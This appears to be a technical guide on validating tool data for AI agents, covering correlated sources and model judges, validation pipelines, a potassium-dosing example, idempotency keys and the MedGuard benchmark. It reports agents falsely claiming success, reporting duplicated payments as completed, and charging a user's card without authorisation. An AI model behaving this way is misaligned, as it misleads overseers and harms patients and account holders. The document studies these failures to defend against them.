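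Medical device rules apply to the software itself. In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside body's assessment before sale. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but only if it's for health professionals and lets them independently review the basis of each recommendation. An agent that changed a dose by itself would be hard to fit into this exemption. An agent that only suggests a dose has to give the doctor enough information to check it, including the patient weight it used, the unit and the date of the measurement.

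## When agreement between sources is evidence

A single error, such as a weight mistyped by a nurse or a wrong price, can reach an agent from several places. If two price services buy their data from the same supplier, an agent that queries both receives the supplier's mistake twice. Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are unlikely to share the same mistake.

### Two sources with a shared cause of error

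Suppose two price services are each wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2% × 2% = 0.04% of cases. Now suppose 30% of each service's errors come from a shared cause, such as a fault at a common supplier. That cause makes both services wrong in 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% of cases. Each service is also wrong about 1.4% of the time from separate causes, and these errors coincide in another 0.02% of cases. Both services are therefore wrong in about 0.62% of cases, about 15 times as often as with independent errors.

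The gap is even wider when both services must give the same wrong value, because two independent errors seldom produce the same number. If one in ten pairs of independent errors happened to match, independent services would agree on a wrong price in 0.004% of cases. The services with the shared supplier would do so in about 0.6%, or 150 times as often. Two sources that give the same wrong balance to the cent are almost certainly repeating a single error.

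Even so, a match between the partly dependent services lowers the chance of a wrong price from 2% to about 0.6%. If both services pass on the same feed, a match leaves the chance at 2%.

A formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier statistical work gives the value of *k* dependent sources in units of independent ones:

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*],

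where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). In the example, *ρ* is about 0.3, so two services are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth 2.7. No number of them is worth more than 3.3. The formula assumes normally distributed errors and describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often sources are wrong together.

Developers sometimes handle dependent reports by telling a model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction with puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports, and the model was given the strength of the dependence between reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports if their errors were independent, 1.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and 1 if the reports were copies,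 so counting each source once is correct only for copies. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability.

### Tracing values to their origin

*Data Fusion* (2015) counts two sources as copying if they get the same part of their data, directly or through others, from a common source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns a similar idea into a practical test that groups sources by "evidence root", the interview, measurement or dataset that produced the evidence. Two queries to one dataset share a root, but two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to an event have different roots. By this test, two apps that display the same bank ledger count as one source, while the bank's ledger and the customer's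 own record of payments count as two.

Models often don't distinguish independent reports from copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on news reports containing false claims about invented people. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none and phi4 accepted 62%, so the models were responding partly to the number of outlets named.

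Both are small models. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims when one report made them and 76% when three copies did, a difference that could be due to chance. It accepted none when told in a note that the reports were reprints of one story. But it also rejected every true claim that came with the note, so it seems to have treated the note as a general warning.

Copies are common in the news. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. Showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of copied lies from roughly 60% to 9%, and its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. But comparing wording to find copies missed every one that a model had rewritten. Looking for new names and figures caught most of those, but only 17% of the articles that journalists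 had based on the same source.

A model can correctly identify two papers as coming from the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, then either a later paper on the same trial or a paper on a separate one. The model was right ten times out of ten when asked which paper was independent. In separate runs, when asked to weigh the evidence, it counted the later paper on the same trial as independent confirmation five times out of five. The results were the same for two other drugs. On two further questions, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four in five runs to none. The test was small, but it suggests grouping sources before asking the model for a conclusion.

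*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes software that applies this grouping as a fixed rule. The software assigns more confidence to a claim when separate chains of sources support it, but not when the chains share an upstream source or a model family. The rule depends on an accurate record of where each value came from.

### Ways to combine sources

| Method | What it tolerates | When it fails |
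|---|---|---|
| Designated authority | Any number of wrong secondary sources | The authority is wrong or out of date |
| Majority | Independent errors in fewer than half of the sources | Copies of one error form the majority |
| Median (the middle value) | One bad source out of three, however large its error | Two of the three share a faulty feed |
| Weighting by past accuracy | Sources known to be poor | A good source develops a new fault, or copies distort the scores |
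| Copy detection | Copiers that repeat recognisable mistakes | Sources copy mostly correct data |

Suppose three services return share prices of $100, $100.20 and $1,000. The median is $100.20, so the wrong price does no harm, whereas the average would be about $400. But if two services use the same outdated feed and return $90, the median is $90 whatever the third one returns.

With three independent sources that are each wrong 2% of the time, at least two are wrong in about 0.12% of cases. If two of them share a feed, the majority value always comes from that feed, so it is wrong 2% of the time, as if the agent had used only one source. The third source is still useful if the agent stops when values disagree instead of taking the majority value.

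### Stock data on 55 websites

In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected 16 kinds of figures on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites every weekday in July 2011. On the day they examined most closely, the sites gave an average of 3.7 different values for each figure, even after the researchers grouped nearly equal values. All the sites agreed on only 17% of the figures. One site had stopped updating on June 1, and without it the remaining sites all agreed on 37%.

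The researchers checked a sample of these conflicts by hand. In 46% of them, the sites used different definitions (one site's dividend might cover a quarter and another's a year), and a vote doesn't settle that kind of conflict. Old data accounted for another 34%. In 6%, a site had matched the stock symbol to the wrong company, and 11% had no clear explanation. One site reported 76 billion where most reported 76 million.

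Relying on one authoritative site didn't remove the errors either. The accuracy of five well-known sites ranged from 83% for Bloomberg, which may have defined some ratios differently, to 94% for Google Finance. These scores are probably too high, because the reference values came from a vote among the same five sites.

The most common value was right for 90.8% of the figures. It was right 98% of the time when more than half of the sites agreed on it, but only 43% of the time when about a tenth did. Eleven of the sites got their data from one company, Financial Content, and two others had merged. Keeping only one site from each group raised the overall accuracy from 90.8% to 92.3%. In a similar test with flight times, where some of the copied data were only 53% accurate, removing copies raised accuracy more, from 86.4% to 92.7%.

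Li and colleagues then compared 16 ways of combining the values. Most of the advanced methods estimate a source's accuracy from its agreement with other sources, so sources that copy each other can appear accurate even when they are wrong. One such method was right for 70.8% of the flight data, well below the simple vote. It reached 87% when the researchers gave it each source's measured accuracy. Accuracy scores should therefore be based on known correct values rather than on agreement between sources.

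Copying between sources can be detected by looking for shared mistakes. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that independent sources seldom make the same mistakes, while shared true values are weak evidence of copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that this method doesn't work when sources copy from a good source.

On the flight data, the method with copy detection scored 94.3%, the best of the 16. On the stock data it scored 89.2%, below the simple vote, because it counted values close to the truth as mistakes and classified the sites that shared them as copiers. When Li and colleagues gave it the correct list of copiers and the accuracy of each site, it scored 95.8%, the best result for stocks. A developer can often find out about copying by asking each supplier where its data come from, which is more reliable than inferring it from the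 values.

With most methods, the results for stocks peaked after adding the best five sites and then declined. The best single site did as well as the best method of combining all 55. The websites have changed since 2011, but this is still a reason not to send an agent to as many sites as possible. For most values, it makes more sense to choose one authoritative source and one independent check that can stop the agent.

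### A second model as a check

Developers can also ask a second language model to check the first, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

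Newer models still have this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. If each is wrong 8% of the time, two of them are both wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. On these figures, a second model would miss about 60% of the first one's errors.

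By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Weaker open models shared few errors with the strong ones (a correlation of 0.07), and a mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models, because the greater independence of its errors didn't make up for their larger number.

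Unanimous agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

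Other studies found more benefit from combining models. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, had 21 members worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it did better than any one of them. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between different models was the best method tested for picking the correct answer from 12 candidates, which the paper attributes to the models' errors being less correlated. The type of question may matter too. Two models that both get a calculation wrong can give different numbers, but if they both get a question with two options wrong, they must give the same answer.

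Neither result shows that a second model can detect wrong tool data. If a price service returns $90 when the price is $100, and both models read that response, they can agree on $90 without either making a mistake of its own. To check the price, the second model needs its own source of prices. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents sharing an upstream tool may add much less information than their number suggests. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) argues mathematically that if several agents know the facts only through the same representation, no statistic of their outputs can separate a correct consensus from a wrong one.

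### Tolerances and false alarms

When an agent compares two sources, it needs a tolerance, the largest difference it accepts between them. A narrower tolerance catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

Suppose the difference between two correct prices follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cents. One price in 200 is wrong, always by 30 cents.

| Tolerance | Correct prices flagged | Wrong prices caught | Flags that are real errors |
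|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 4.6% | 84% | 8.5% |
| 30 cents | 0.27% | 50% | 48% |
| 40 cents | 0.006% | 16% | 93% |

None of these tolerances catches most errors while raising few false alarms. All three would catch a price in the wrong unit, so a wide tolerance is enough for that fault. Large moves in real prices are also more common than a bell curve predicts, which adds false alarms.

A tolerance should usually scale with the value being compared. Li and colleagues instead used a single tolerance for each kind of figure, set at 1% of the median of all its values. If the median share price is $30, the tolerance is 30 cents for every share, which is 10% of a $3 price but only 0.1% of a $300 price.

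When errors are rare, most flags can be false even if the check seems accurate, as with mislabelled blood samples. Suppose that 0.5% of tool responses are wrong, and that a check catches 90% of them and flags 2% of the correct ones. In 100,000 responses, 500 are wrong and the check catches 450. It also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 correct responses. Only 450 of the 2,440 flagged responses, or 18%, are actually wrong.

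If 5% of responses were wrong, 70% of the flags from the same check would point to real errors. A check that works well on test data with many planted errors can therefore produce mostly false alarms in everyday use.

A second check on the flagged responses can remove many of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 405 real errors and 40 false alarms remain flagged, so 91% of the flags are real. However, the two checks together miss 95 errors, up from 50 with the first alone. The second check also removes fewer false alarms if both tend to flag the same correct values, such as prices during a sudden market move.

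### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth its cost on average if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*.

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of running it and handling its false alarms. The table applies the rule to a customer's question about a share price and to a $500,000 share order. All amounts are assumed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Small query | Large order |
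|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the value is wrong | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| *d* | Share of errors the check catches | 90% | 90% |
| *L* | Loss if an error gets through | $1 | $10,000 |
| *c* | Cost of running the check | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| *f* | Share of correct values the check flags | 2% | 2% |
| *r* | Cost of a false alarm | $2 | $20 |
| *pdL* | Average loss prevented | $0.0045 | $45 |
| *c* + (1 − *p*)*fr* | Average cost | $0.05 | $0.90 |

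The check costs 11 times what it saves on the small query, but saves 50 times its cost on the large order. At these costs, it is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $11 for the query or $200 for the order. Most of the check's cost on the query comes from false alarms, so a cheaper data source would barely change the result. Showing the price with its date and a short warning, without involving a person, would lower *r* and might make the check worthwhile for the query.

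The detection rate *d* has to account for causes of error that the sources share. If the second source for the large order uses the same feed as the first, checking against it would catch almost none of the feed's errors. The average loss prevented would then fall from $45 towards zero, even though $10,000 is still at stake.

The rule uses only average losses, so it treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million like a certain loss of $1,000. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should check more often than the rule suggests. Some harm can't reasonably be given a price. The developer should require a check before an agent changes a drug dose or sends an irreversible payment, regardless of the formula's result.

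The rule is also applied to each decision separately, but a faulty feed can affect 1,000 orders in the same minute. The chance of error *p* is hard to estimate for silent faults, and it can rise suddenly when an attacker is causing the errors. The detection rate can also fall over time. If most flags are false, staff may start to dismiss them without looking, as some hospital laboratories do with their alerts, and real errors then get through even when the check flags them.

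## Checking data between the tool and the agent

Ordinary software between the agent and its tools can run most of the checks described so far. It inspects each request before it reaches the tool and each response before the model reads it. When the agent changes a record, the software also checks whether the change took effect. These checks form the first part of a validation pipeline.

### Eight stages

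| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request check | The agent's tool call and the patient or account it is working on | A valid call, or an error the agent can correct | A valid call for the wrong test or period |
| Format | The raw response | Values in named fields | A well-formed wrong value |
| Identity | The entries and the patient or account in the request | Entries for that patient or account only | Another patient's blood under the right name |
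| As-of time | The entries' times and an age limit | Entries recent enough to use | A newer entry missing from the response |
| Unit and range | Each value, its unit and the permitted range | Values in the expected unit | A wrong value that looks ordinary |
| Completeness | The entries, the total count and any link to more pages | The whole list | A result that never reached the source |
| Second source | The chosen value and an independent reading | A match or a difference | An error that both sources share |
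| Provenance | The value and a log of the steps so far | The value with its source, times and checks | An error made at the source |

The cheap checks come first, so a response about the wrong patient never reaches the more expensive comparison.

### A potassium result on the second page

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 300 tasks in simulated medical records. In one kind of task, the agent looks up a patient's latest potassium level and orders oral potassium if the level is below a limit. The dose is 10 mEq (milliequivalents) for every 0.1 below the limit. Both too little and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

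Suppose the limit is 3.5, it is 10:15 on Monday, and the patient has had 14 potassium tests in the past week. The hospital's system returns ten results per page, oldest first. The newest result on the first page is 3.6, from blood drawn at 18:00 on Sunday. The second page has a result of 3.1 from 07:30 on Monday. An agent that reads only the first page orders nothing, but the patient needs (3.5 − 3.1) ÷ 0.1 × 10 = 40 mEq of potassium.

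The request check confirms that the call contains the right patient number and the code for potassium in blood. The response passes the format and identity checks because every entry has a number, a unit, a time and the right patient. It also passes the check on as-of time because Sunday's result, although not the latest, is 16 hours old and the age limit for this task is 24 hours.

Potassium has the same numerical value in mmol/L and mEq/L, so the software can accept either unit. A level of 3.1 in those units would appear as about 12.1 in milligrams per decilitre, which the range check would stop. But red blood cells that burst in the tube release potassium, so a true level of 3.1 may be reported as 4.2, which looks normal and would pass the range check.

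The completeness check catches the missing result. The response links to a second page, so the software fetches that page and runs the new entries through the earlier checks. It then chooses 3.1, the result with the latest draw time. Sorting by the time of the last update could give the wrong answer, because the laboratory may have corrected Saturday's result an hour ago. If a system gives neither a link nor a total, the software can request each day separately and compare the total number of results with the number in the longer list.

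A better request would have avoided much of the problem. *MedicalRSI* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own instructions. For a similar task, the agent wrote a rule to search only the past 24 hours, ask for up to 1,000 results, and choose the one with the latest observation time. It solved nine of ten tasks with these instructions and seven without them. The sample is tiny, but the rule is sensible. The software should still check for further pages, since a server may return fewer results than the request allows.

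For a second source, the agent could use a blood gas analyser on the ward, which measures potassium in a different sample on a different machine. A copy of the 3.1 in a doctor's note would add no new evidence. Comparing the result with Sunday's 3.6 would not raise an alarm, because the 14% fall is within the limits of −19% to +22% that the Barcelona hospital used for its delta check.

Finally, the software attaches the result's provenance: the record number, the laboratory, the times of the blood draw, publication and retrieval, the number of pages read and the checks passed. It should store these details where the model can't change them, for example in a signed tool receipt.

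### Accept, fetch again, mark or stop

The software then has four choices:

- It accepts a value that has passed every required check.
- It fetches the value again if a new request could fix the problem, such as a timeout, a missing page or an expired copy. It should limit the number of attempts.
- It marks the value as unverified if a check could not run and the user only wants information. If the ward's analyser is offline, for instance, the agent can report 3.1 and say that nobody has confirmed it.
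- It stops if the response concerns the wrong patient, if two sources disagree by more than the tolerance, or if an action depends on an unverified value.

Because agents tend to disregard such labels, the software itself should block any order or payment that depends on an unverified value.

### Rules learned from past responses

Writing range and consistency rules by hand takes time, especially for an agent with hundreds of tools. *Outcome Monitors* describes software that learns these rules from earlier, correct responses. It records which types each field contains, which numbers are always positive, which categories occur, which dates come before others and which numbers have a fixed arithmetic relation. A rule must hold in every example, and the software needs a minimum number of examples to accept it, such as three to call a number "always positive".

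When a tool's response breaks a learned rule, the software adds a notice naming the rule and listing other tools the agent could try. In tests with injected silent faults, four models completed 10.9% of tasks without these notices and 28.1% with them. Notices without the list of tools had no measurable benefit. The learned rules flagged 79.6% of the faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct responses. An earlier check of the schema alone flagged 55% of faults and 18% of correct responses.

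These faults broke the kinds of rule that the software can learn. When the researchers used faults based on failures in a live system, detection fell to about 46%, and the notices did not raise the number of completed tasks. The software caught 25 of 30 faults that showed in a number or other structured value, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. This helps explain why the learned rules in Dip and colleagues' test were useless when a tool ignored a filter and returned a correct count of the wrong set.

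In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on commands that agents run on a computer. The rules produced a notice in 68 of 225 runs with a hidden problem and in 57 of 225 without one. Learned rules can find impossible values with little effort, but developers should measure how often they raise correct and false alarms on the actual tools before relying on them.

### Commands that succeed without acting

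The hidden problem in that test was an unanswered confirmation prompt. Many commands prompt for confirmation before they delete files or change a database. The harness often closes the command's input, so the command receives no answer, falls back on its default and exits. Yang and colleagues ran 156 such commands with closed input, and 18 (11.5%) returned the code for success without doing what the agent had requested. Another 12 went ahead without confirmation. Seven of the eight harnesses they tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

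Keeping the input open causes a different problem, because the command waits for an answer until it reaches a time limit. RECEIPT, the researchers' software, keeps the input open and checks the operating system to see what each process is waiting for. After a confirmed wait of one second, it interrupts the command and reports to the agent which program requested input and what it requested. It also marks anything the command did earlier as unverified.

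In 225 runs with five models, false claims of success fell from 34 with closed input to 9 with RECEIPT, and completed tasks rose from 153 to 176. There were 20 false claims when the software interrupted the command without passing its question on to the agent. Stopping the wait therefore seems to help, and telling the agent what happened seems to help further.

RECEIPT reported 102 of 120 waiting commands and raised no false alarms in 119 other runs. It missed three of the remaining 18 because they kept drawing a progress symbol while they waited. The five models tested are fairly old, and every task in the test depended on an unanswered question. Such waits are much rarer in practice, affecting 1,345 calls across 89,047 public agent runs. RECEIPT also can't detect whether a command that ran to the end had the right effect. To check that for an order or a payment, the software has to read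 the order or payment record.

### When an order times out

At 10:16, the agent orders 40 mEq of potassium and the request times out. The timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. The order may have been lost, may already be in the record, or may still be on its way. The table shows how much potassium ends up ordered in the record.

| What happened to the first order | Repeat at once | Give up | Look for the order, then decide |
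|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 40 mEq | None | 40 mEq |
| It is in the record | 80 mEq | 40 mEq | 40 mEq |
| It arrives after the agent looks | 80 mEq | 40 mEq | 80 mEq |

The timeout looks the same in all three cases, so the agent must check for an existing order before repeating it. Repeating it immediately doubles the dose if the first order succeeded, and giving up leaves the patient untreated if it failed.

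The search has to compare the record before and after the request. If a doctor also ordered 40 mEq on Sunday, an agent that only looks for such an order will find Sunday's and conclude that its own went through. The software should save the list of orders before it sends the request, then look for exactly one new order with the right patient, drug and dose.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with payments. An agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment returned an error after the money had moved. In one run, the agent checked its payments and continued with the other seven people. In another, it started again and paid the first coworker twice. The extra $200 emptied the account, so the agent charged the last payment to the user's card. The task's scoring missed the duplicate because it checked only who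 had received money and whether each payment was $200.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks before it retries. The check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the wrapper repeats the action only if the result is "false". At the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicated actions from 72% to 20% in one task and from 76% to 20% in another. Each figure comes from only 25 runs with one small model. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, because each retry could duplicate an action.

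### Orders still on their way

The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to handle. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email. When a request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. That rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

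Better reasoning can't fully prevent an agent from repeating a request that was only delayed. Until the delayed request arrives, the agent can read only what it could read if the request had been lost. An agent that will eventually repeat a lost request will therefore also repeat one that is delayed long enough.

Waiting before checking works if the developer knows the longest possible delay. When requests arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. Agents also duplicated fewer actions when the service offered no way to check (13%) than when it did (28% to 31%), because without one they usually asked a person instead of trusting a search that couldn't yet show the request. If a hospital's system has no known maximum delay, the agent should report the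 potassium order as uncertain and let a person resolve it.

### Request keys

Payment systems have a better remedy, called a request key or idempotency key. Before the first attempt, the customer's software creates a unique code for one intended payment and sends it with every attempt. The payment service stores the code with the outcome. If the same code arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome without moving more money. This works even if the repeat arrives before the original request.

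Li compared the services' normal rules, under which only a few tools accepted keys, with a version in which every action that could be duplicated accepted one. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate for four models. In the last column, a guard also attached keys automatically and checked before retrying.

| What happened to the request | Normal rules | Keys accepted everywhere | Keys and guard |
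|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| It succeeded, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| It was still on its way | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Half of a batch succeeded | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The key has to stay the same when the agent retries. Among requests that arrived late, Li found no duplicates in 432 retries with the original key. Duplicates occurred in 68% of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key, and in both cases where the agent made up a new key. *FinalityBench* (2026), a test of payments that settle late, found the same difference between reused and new keys. The harness should therefore create and reuse the key rather than leave this to the agent.

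Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent, the action, its details and a block of time. This is risky because, with one-hour blocks, a payment at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 get different keys, while two intended payments of $50 to the same person in the same block get the same key. A random key stored with each intended payment avoids both problems.

Keys also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes keeping them for 24 hours by default. If a payment times out on Friday evening and the software retries on Monday morning, the service no longer has the key and may pay again. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that a draft internet standard for these keys lets the service choose how long to keep them, without explaining how customers can make sure their retries fall within that time.

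Some services don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a protocol that requires one for changes to a purchase in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in its Model Context Protocol version. An agent using the Model Context Protocol version can omit the key and pay twice without breaking the schema.

A key prevents a second payment, but the agent still needs to find out what happened to the first. In *TrustBound* (2026), a design for payments by agents, the software rejects a repeat after a lost reply and compares its record with the payment provider's before closing the case. This comparison matters because agents are poor at reporting such errors. In Li's test, they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

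### MedToolFault and MedGuard

Zhan and colleagues tested many of these checks together on medical records. Their benchmark, MedToolFault, adds six classes of fault to tasks from MedAgentBench:

1. The record system no longer accepts the name of a search field.
2. The service returns a temporary error.
3. The response is stale or incomplete.
4. The response contains another patient's results.
5. A preliminary result from a cache conflicts with the final one.
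6. A request to change the record times out, and the agent can't tell whether the change took effect.

MedAgentBench originally checked only the wording of an agent's order and never carried it out, so it couldn't show whether a retry created a duplicate. MedToolFault carries out the orders and counts a run as a safe success only if the answer is right and the record contains the required change and no forbidden ones, such as a duplicate order or an order for the wrong patient.

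MedGuard, the researchers' protective software, follows links to further pages, checks the patient and the test code, and keeps only final or corrected results. Before a new order, it lists equivalent orders already in the record, and if the request times out, it lists them again. If exactly one new order has appeared, MedGuard treats the request as successful. If none has, it retries once. If several have, or if the search fails, it treats the outcome as undetermined.

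The main test ran nine configurations of eight open models, each with at most about 14 billion parameters, on 255 tasks, 60 of which required a change to the record. Configurations failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with a fault, even on tasks they had solved without one. MedGuard raised safe success on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning gained the most. Across all tasks with a fault, its success rate rose from 44.8% to 88.6%, about the same as its rate without faults.

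MedGuard also prevented duplicate orders when a request had succeeded but the reply was lost. With MedGuard, none of the nine configurations duplicated an order in 60 such runs. With an ordinary retry, Qwen3-8B duplicated orders in 51.

To find out whether instructions alone would do as well, the researchers gave agents a checklist for verifying patients, results and changes, with access to the same tools. They also tried giving agents the evidence from the checks without acting on it for them. These are the shares of fault runs that ended in safe success:

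| Model | No protection | Checklist | Evidence only | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

MedGuard was clearly better than the checklist for these three models, but the difference was uncertain for a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. MedGuard also helped the three when the researchers limited every agent to 12 tool calls, including MedGuard's own, so the benefit didn't come only from allowing more calls. Removing the checks on reads or on writes reduced success in all three. This is good evidence for putting the checks in software, at least for small models, but nobody has run the same comparison on the leading models.

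### Where MedGuard fails

More successful runs did not always mean fewer unsafe states, which are forbidden changes to the record. The table shows the number of unsafe states among 202 fault runs that required an action.

| Model | Safe success under faults, without and with MedGuard | Unsafe states, without and with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% → 75.9% | 36 → 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% → 75.6% | 73 → 48 |
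| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% → 46.0% | 67 → 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% → 13.5% | 125 → 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% → 14.1% | 22 → 71 |

Llama and Phi solved few tasks even without faults. Their unsafe states may have risen because MedGuard helped them get far enough to place an order, which they then got wrong. But unsafe states also rose for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which did best overall, so model weakness can't fully explain the rise. A hospital that measured only completed tasks would miss the increase in unsafe states.

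MedGuard relies on a new order appearing in the record at once and on nobody else placing the same order. When the researchers hid a successful order from the next search, all four models they tested failed in all 60 runs. This is the same problem as the late-arriving order in the potassium example, and checking the record can't solve it. When another user placed an equivalent order at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard, compared with 3 without it.

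The test may also overstate MedGuard's benefit. It gives MedGuard a reliable source to query again, which a real hospital may not have. Some temporary errors occurred during MedGuard's own preparatory searches and were gone by the time the agent made its request. When the researchers moved the error to the agent's request, GPT-OSS-20B did 2.75 points worse with MedGuard than without it. On 100 questions from another set of records, MedGuard clearly improved the results of two of four models, but it wasn't clearly better than the checklist for any of them.

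In a further set of tasks, the most avoidable failure occurred when MedGuard replaced the record system's detailed errors, which showed what was wrong with a search, with a general message that verification had failed. Qwen3.5-9B kept sending invalid searches and never placed the required orders. With MedGuard, its successes fell from 481 to 297 of 732 under faults, and from 125 to 69 of 138 without faults. Its unsafe states fell from 12 to zero, but it also completed far fewer tasks. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 519 to 726 successes on the same tasks, so the effect depends on the model. Protective software should pass on the original error along with its own message, although the researchers haven't tested whether this would restore the lost successes.

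## Reviewing answers and actions before they take effect

An agent that receives correct data can still misreport a blood result, order a drug without the test that should come first, or claim to have sent a payment it never sent. The last chance to prevent harm is just before the answer reaches the user or the action changes a record. A coded rule, a second model or a person can review the answer or action at that point, and each is good at catching different errors.

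| Reviewer | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coded rule | Mismatches somebody has defined, such as an order for a different patient from the one in the request | A false statement that breaks no rule |
| Second model | Changes of meaning, such as a "possible" fracture that becomes a definite one | A wrong value that looks well supported |
| Person | Facts outside the record, such as a patient's weight today or a supplier's real bank account | Errors hidden among many alerts or behind a convincing source |

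### What a model judge needs to read

Developers often use a second model, called a judge, to decide whether an agent's work is correct and safe. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested how much the judge's verdict depends on what it reads. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of tasks in MedAgentBench's simulated medical records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The eight types of error included a wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, and a skipped laboratory check. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

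A judge that flags everything catches every error, so Ghafouri subtracted the share of correct runs a judge flagged from the share of matching faulty runs it flagged. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0. These are the averages for the six judges when they had instructions to examine each step:

| What the judge read | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Score when the error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
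|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the tool responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer couldn't pick out the faulty runs. Under a more general instruction, they still couldn't, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. An agent that skips a blood test can place the same order and give the same final answer as an agent that did the test, so no judge could tell them apart from the answer alone.

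The tool calls show that the agent requested a potassium result, but only the tool's response contains the number. A judge who can't read that response can't tell whether an agent that reported 4.1 should have reported 3.1. When judges could read the tool responses, their score on misreported values like this rose from about zero to 0.63.

Adding the agent's reasoning lowered that score to 0.45. The reasoning may have made the false value more convincing, but Ghafouri didn't test why the score fell. Adding the reasoning didn't improve the overall results either, so a developer has good reason to give the judge the actions and tool responses without the reasoning.

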